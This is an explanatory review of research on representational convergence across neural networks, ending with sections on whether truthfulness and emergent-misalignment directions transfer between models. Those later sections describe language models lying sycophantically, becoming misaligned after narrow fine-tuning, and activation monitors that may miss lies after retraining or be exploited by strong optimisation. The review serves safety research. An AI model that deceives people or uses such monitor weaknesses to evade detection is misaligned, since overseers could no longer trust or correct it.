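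### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 image classification tasks were more alike than weaker models were. Most of the 78 were small networks, and many of these had learned from artificial images, so unusual training data may explain part of the difference. Mahner and colleagues later found almost no relation between universality and either accuracy or size in their 162 vision models, though they compared individual dimensions rather than whole representations.

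The main test used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then took the highest alignment score over all pairs of layers, with $k=10$. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. More detailed captions also raised the alignment, as expected if missing information limits it.

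The highest scores were about 0.16, well above the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. At that score, the models agreed on fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is due to noise or to major differences.

### Similarity that comes from width and depth

Many earlier studies used another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of items. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the first model's activation vectors for items $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the average vector, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the second model. Then

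$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes each model's table of similarities between inputs, centers it, reads it as one long list of numbers, and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the result, and the models can have different widths. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend toward convergence when they used CKA. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours, partly because CKA also counts exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

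Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA can be high for unrelated models. CKA compares two models' tables of similarities between items. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so in a wide model each item may be similar only to itself, and any two models with this property have similar tables. For independent random vectors with $d$ coordinates and $n$ items, the expected score is about $d/(d+n)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but it still rises with width. The chance level for nearest-neighbour similarity does not depend on width.

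Depth has a similar effect. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while a 12-layer and an 80-layer model have 960. The highest of 960 noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of 144, so deeper models look more similar when researchers report only the best pair.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, searched all layer pairs again, and repeated this many times to find how high the best score gets by chance. They then adjusted the real score for this chance level in the same way as Mahner and colleagues.

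They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia data. The table shows how strongly the alignment scores correlated with the language models' ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall fit after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
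| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a common global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it. The global trend is much weaker after correction but may not have vanished, since the correlation is still 0.45.

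In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items into one network with the least total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared.

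After the same correction, this measure also rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968 over the 204 pairs. Some of this close agreement arises because the tree is not a purely global measure. It always links each item to its single nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local.

In a second, more convincing test, You and colleagues kept the same links but gave less credit to those whose lengths differed between the models. As they made this requirement stricter, the trend with model size flattened for both neighbours and trees. Models therefore seem to agree increasingly on which items belong together, but much less on how far apart they are.

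### Fifteen million images

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the surviving agreement is local. With only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection and may not resemble it closely. Two models can agree on these neighbours just because the collection contains no better matches.

To test this, they kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near duplicates. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%, the score stayed about the same.

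A larger collection does not necessarily lower the score. Pairs of models with the same modality, such as DINOv2 and the vision part of CLIP, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. This is good evidence that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on fine detail, and that two vision models or two language models agree on much more.

The relation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models also depends on the size of the collection. With a million items and ten neighbours, better language models no longer aligned better with DINOv2, but the trend returned when Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. In a separate test on the original 1,024 items, they extended the comparison to 55 language models. When ability was measured by text prediction and common sense benchmarks, the newer models partly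 continued the old trend. When it was measured by four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, their alignment levelled off, and the old trend line predicted it less accurately than the new models' average did. The only vision models tested were DINOv2 models, so better vision models might still raise the alignment.

Short captions could explain the missing detail, so Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved the alignment between images and text, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By then, image–text alignment had reached 83–92% of the alignment between different vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA, which compares the ranking of all distances. The three main directions of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Agreement measured by RSA was 0.75 with those three directions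 alone and fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest.

Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either re-examination, although Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's authors, for discussing their disagreements. Huh and colleagues had already suggested that missing information would limit alignment but left open whether this limit would matter in practice, and Koepke and colleagues say it does. Alexei Efros, who worked on the Koepke paper and has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, told Quanta Magazine in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that he thinks the hypothesis's authors are wrong.

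Two models can share features and still disagree about which items are nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues describe a query photograph of a car for which the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both models could represent pose and make but weight them differently. If a difference in pose adds 3 to the distance in the vision model and 1 in the language model, and a difference in make adds 1 and 3 respectively, then a car in the same pose but of another make is closer in the vision model, and a car of the same make in another pose is closer in the language model. The collapse at 15 million items therefore shows that the models organise detail differently, but leaves open how many features they share.

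### Identical features with a lower score

Superposition can hide common features in a similar way. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, study a model whose activations are $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the values of $n$ features and the columns of $A$ are their directions in $m$ dimensions. If $m$ is less than $n$, the directions must overlap. The similarity of two items is then

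$$y_i^{\top}y_j = z_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_j = z_i^{\top}G\,z_j.$$

The Gram matrix $G = A^{\top}A$ contains the dot product of every two feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA over many items is approximately the cosine similarity between the two models' Gram matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}}.$$

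The score therefore depends on how each model packs its features as well as on which features it has. A small example shows what follows. Two models each represent the same four features in two dimensions by giving pairs of features opposite directions. Model A pairs feature 1 with 2 and feature 3 with 4, while model B pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4:

$$G_a = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
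G_b = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If features are never negative and paired features rarely occur together, a ReLU can recover all four from either model. But the two matrices' nonzero entries overlap only on the diagonal. The sum of their entrywise products is 4, and the sum of squares in each is 8, so CKA is $4/8 = 0.5$.

Two other models, C and D, each have four dimensions and represent one feature per dimension. C represents features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and D represents 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their Gram matrices contain only ones and zeros on the diagonal, with three ones in common, so CKA is $3/4 = 0.75$. C and D share fewer features than A and B but score higher, because A and B have to compress theirs.

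Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with 1,000 features per model, where some pairs that shared only some features scored higher than more compressed pairs with identical features. They show that two models with the same $n$ features, each assigned independent random directions in $m$ dimensions, score about $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the score is roughly 0.1. Independent directions are close to a worst case, since real networks may pack their features in similar ways and real features are correlated.

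### What a whole-space score leaves open

High scores can mislead as well, because CKA gives strong features much more weight than weak ones. Suppose that two models each have ten perpendicular features and share only one. If the shared feature's direction is three times as long as the others, its entry in each Gram matrix is 9, and the entries for the other nine features are 1. CKA is then $81/90 = 0.90$, whereas A and B scored 0.5 with identical features. We can't convert a CKA score into the share of concepts two models have in common without knowing how strong and how compressed their features are.

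*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of comparison tests they pass, instead of by a single score. This would separate agreement on which items are neighbours from agreement on how far apart items are. But each test would still compare relations between items, and those relations depend on how the models weight and pack their features.

A rise in similarity with model size is also ambiguous. Larger models are wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may also compress their features less, which would raise the score even if the features stayed the same. Shuffling captions corrects for the chance level but not for compression. With unlimited items, the chance level of CKA falls to zero, but A and B would still score 0.5. A measure of convergence would have to correct for compression too.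 Compression might also contribute to the trend in nearest neighbours that remained after shuffling, but Liu and colleagues leave local measures to future work.

They recommend comparing features, for example with sparse autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, ordinary autoencoders recovered much, but not all, of the alignment that compression had hidden. They also tested the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence of common features, because they trained the autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents. Training the autoencoders separately would avoid that problem, but Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained autoencoders disagree even within a single model. Lan and colleagues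 did train theirs separately, but their SVCCA and RSA scores cover only the latents they could pair.

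## Directions for truthfulness and misaligned behaviour in different models

Some safety methods depend on a particular concept recurring after retraining, which developers cannot determine from a score for a whole representation or an average over thousands of features. Suppose a monitor reads a model's activations and raises an alarm when the model represents its own answer as false. If a retrained model represents falsehood differently, the monitor may miss lies it used to catch, even if most other features are unchanged. The same problem arises if developers define an AI system's goal using a concept the system has learned, such as harm to people.

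### Finding and testing a direction

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to subtract averages. Researchers run the model on a set of texts $P$ that have a property and a set $N$ that lack it, take the activation vector $h(x)$ for each text at one layer, and compute

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x).$$

Suppose true statements have an average activation of (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0), so only the first coordinate distinguishes the two groups. A detector built from this direction labels a new statement at (2.6, 4) as true because its first coordinate is above the midpoint, 2. Researchers can also train a linear classifier, called a probe, and use its weights as the direction.

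Detection shows only that the direction carries information about the concept. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ during text generation, or remove the direction from the activations, and check whether the behaviour changes. The two tests can give different results. For instance, if the true statements in $P$ are also longer than the false ones in $N$, $v$ partly represents length and may separate the two sets perfectly while having little to do with truth.

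### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of narrow fine-tuning. Jan Betley and colleagues trained chat models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly on unrelated questions. Other groups got the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

Using the Qwen2.5 family, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies of one model that become misaligned in different ways learn the same direction for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions from different copies mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also found that removing one copy's direction from other copies reduced their misaligned behaviour.

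As in other comparisons of fine-tuned models, the shared starting weights make this weaker evidence of universality than agreement between models trained from scratch would be. If the base model already represents harmful advice, each fine-tuning run only has to strengthen that feature, and the runs will agree without having learned anything independently. Shone and Dunlap, whose fine-tuned models included emergently misaligned ones, report that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. Lin's earlier *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task* compared a pretrained GPT-2 with an untrained one after teaching both the same decision-making task. The pretrained model relied heavily on representations it already had, while the other developed different mechanisms more specific to the task.

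Models fine-tuned from the same base model do not necessarily learn similar directions. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 32-billion-parameter Qwen and Olmo models with more varied training data. Training on one dataset taught the models unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and also caused some misalignment. The researchers also rewrote two of the datasets as programming exercises with the same content.

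| Base model | Training data of the two copies | Mean cosine similarity across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

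The fifth row shows that changing only the format of the medical advice lowers the similarity to 0.46, well below the 0.80 between medical advice and musical taste. Some of the agreement in the original result may therefore arise because all the datasets are ordinary conversations.

The difference also affects interventions. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%, so that direction would not have worked as a general correction. Without a random direction for comparison, it is unclear how much of the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

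Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, rather than switching on a general evil character. The closer a prompt's activations in the base model were to the average for the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern consistently. If so, copies of a model trained on different kinds of bad advice resemble each other because their training data occupy similar regions of the base model's activation space.

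Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether the same parts of the model produce the misalignment direction after different fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the base model, and measured how far this moved the activations toward the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three were among the top five in all three copies, whereas three random sets of five would almost never have even one head in common.

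Replacing a copy's top five heads with the base model's versions lowered the share of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for two of the copies, but the test had only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from example answers that the medical copy had written, which could make the copies look more alike than they are. The heads come from the base model, so the result is again about what fine-tuning reuses.

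### Truthfulness across datasets

Research on truthfulness has mostly tested whether a direction found on one kind of statement works on another kind in the same model. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that it often does. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of each statement. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording classifier was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes for the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were right 96% and 99% of the time. Surface wording therefore does not explain the probes' accuracy.

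Probes did much worse when trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on "smaller than" statements. They were right only 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. It may have learned that statements tend to be true when the first number is high, which holds for "larger than" but is reversed for "smaller than". The smaller model's probe seems to have learned something similar.

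Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar reversal that depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on ordinary statements but ranked almost every negated one the wrong way round. A probe trained on the same statements in the middle layers handled negation well. For arithmetic, and for counting facts across a list of cities, probes could read truth only in later layers. Someone comparing two models at badly chosen layers could therefore conclude that they represent truth differently when they only compute it at different depths.

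*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks have nearly perpendicular weight vectors in Qwen, Phi and Llama models, and concludes that no universal truth direction exists. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. They weight the comparison of two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$, by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations:

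$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) look almost opposite, with an ordinary cosine of −0.8. But if uncorrelated activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is $(100-9)/(100+9) = 0.83$, and the probes would rank most statements alike. In Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

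Ying and colleagues tested probes on five kinds of truth, in definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They largely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC there was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them, so a general direction exists, but training on ordinary facts alone would not have found it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had taken the same approach with more than 40 datasets and also found that varied training data made probes transfer better.

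The general direction was better for detection than for steering. Steering with most of the directions specific to one kind of statement slightly strengthened Llama 3.1 8B's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while steering with the general direction slightly weakened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

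Further training can also change how the concepts relate. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A monitor built for a base model could therefore become much worse at detecting these lies when developers turn the model into an assistant.

Model families that each have a truth direction may still represent truth differently. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that honesty-related differences were spread over many dimensions in Gemma 2 models but lay almost along a single line in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. So one direction might capture nearly the whole concept in Llama but only part of it in Gemma.

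### Carrying a direction into another model

A stricter test fits a linear map between two models' activations, then uses it to transfer a direction from one model to the other. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a map of the form $h_B \approx A h_A + p$. A direction computed as the difference between two average activations can be mapped with the matrix $A$ alone, because the offset $p$ cancels in the subtraction.

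Directions often transfer between models in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes trained on Pythia-70m were about as accurate on Pythia-160m as probes trained there directly. The same method transferred vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B that change the language of a model's answers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map between the unembedding matrices of Llama 3 models, and most steering vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model. However, models in the same family usually share much of their training data and design.

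*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* provides better evidence that models learn similar representations independently, because each of its models was trained on a different language. The researchers took an English model's representation of a concept, rotated it into the coordinates of a French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model, and inserted it there. They had fitted the rotation to whole sentences, not to the facts they transferred. The output moved toward the inserted content in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% when the representation came from the same model. This shows that factual content can transfer between the models, but not that a concept such as honesty would transfer as well.

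To detect deception across model families, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, so it doesn't need a common coordinate system. A probe trained on one family detected lies in two others with an average AUROC of 0.93. However, Nyoma elicited the lies with a role-play prompt instructing the models to lie, and the honest answers with short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise role-play. The average fell to 0.82 when both the family and the method of eliciting lies changed. Adding the deception direction to a model's activations produced incoherent text rather than lies in all eight trials.

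Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, ran the most thorough test across model families. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code, then computed a direction for each by subtracting the base model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same 115 prompts. Syed measured misbehaviour narrowly, by counting answers that contained code or referred to insecure programming when the question had not asked for either. The table shows how many fewer such answers each model gave after Syed subtracted a direction, with results for the model's own direction in bold.

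| Direction from | In Qwen | In Gemma | In Llama | In Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | **38** | 0 | 46 | 25 |
| Gemma | 43 | **21** | 23 | 20 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | **51** | 0 |
| Ministral | 1 | 0 | 13 | **38** |

Six of the twelve transfers reduced the behaviour substantially, but they seem to have done so by disturbing the model generally. Gemma's direction worked better in Qwen than Qwen's own, which would be strange if the map had simply located the same concept. Syed therefore compared each successful transfer with control directions of the same length, such as random ones. In all six cases, at least one control achieved half the transfer's reduction or more. The models' own directions clearly passed these tests in three of the four families.

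The families could still have a common direction. Syed fitted each map to only 115 prompts, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so many different maps would fit about equally well but send the misalignment direction to different places. A map fitted to millions of tokens might do better.

### Natural abstractions and unusual cases

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect important concepts to recur. It proposes that most high-level human concepts are "natural", meaning that many kinds of mind or machine would learn roughly the same ones. For example, a litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but almost everything that matters at a distance depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. The paper argues that any system that has to predict the world with limited memory should learn these summaries,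 whatever its design.

In slides on the hypothesis, Wentworth adds that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does. If predicting a planet's orbit required the position of every rock on it, nobody could have discovered the laws of motion. The hypothesis could also help explain how people come to use the same words for the same things. If it holds for the things people care about, an AI system would probably already have concepts for them, and developers would only need to find those concepts and direct the system's goals towards them.

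A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that human languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, for example for the colour blue, even though human brains are nearly identical in design. This argument is strongest for concepts whose boundaries depend on human choices. People decide whether a misleading true statement counts as a lie, for example, whereas temperature has a physical definition. Current language models learn from much of the same human writing, so agreement between them is limited evidence about systems with very different experience.

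Two models may also agree on ordinary examples but disagree on unusual ones. Suppose two training runs produce detectors for harmful answers that agree on 99.9% of ordinary answers. The detectors would appear to share a concept by any measure in this field, but they would still disagree on about ten of 10,000 candidate answers. If an AI system searches for the answer that the first detector rates as safest, it may well choose one of those ten, because a mistake by the detector can produce an unusually good rating. Average agreement therefore matters less as the search gets stronger.

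In the truthfulness experiments, probes for the two Llama 2 models were almost equally accurate on negated translations, at 96% and 99%, but on "smaller than" statements one was nearly always wrong and the other was close to chance. Most of the other failures, such as those on sycophantic lies, occurred within a single model, so they show how probes can fail on a concept's edge cases but not that two models differ on those cases. To test for such differences directly, researchers could train the same language model from two random seeds, build a detector for the same concept in each, and search for the inputs on which the detectors disagree most.
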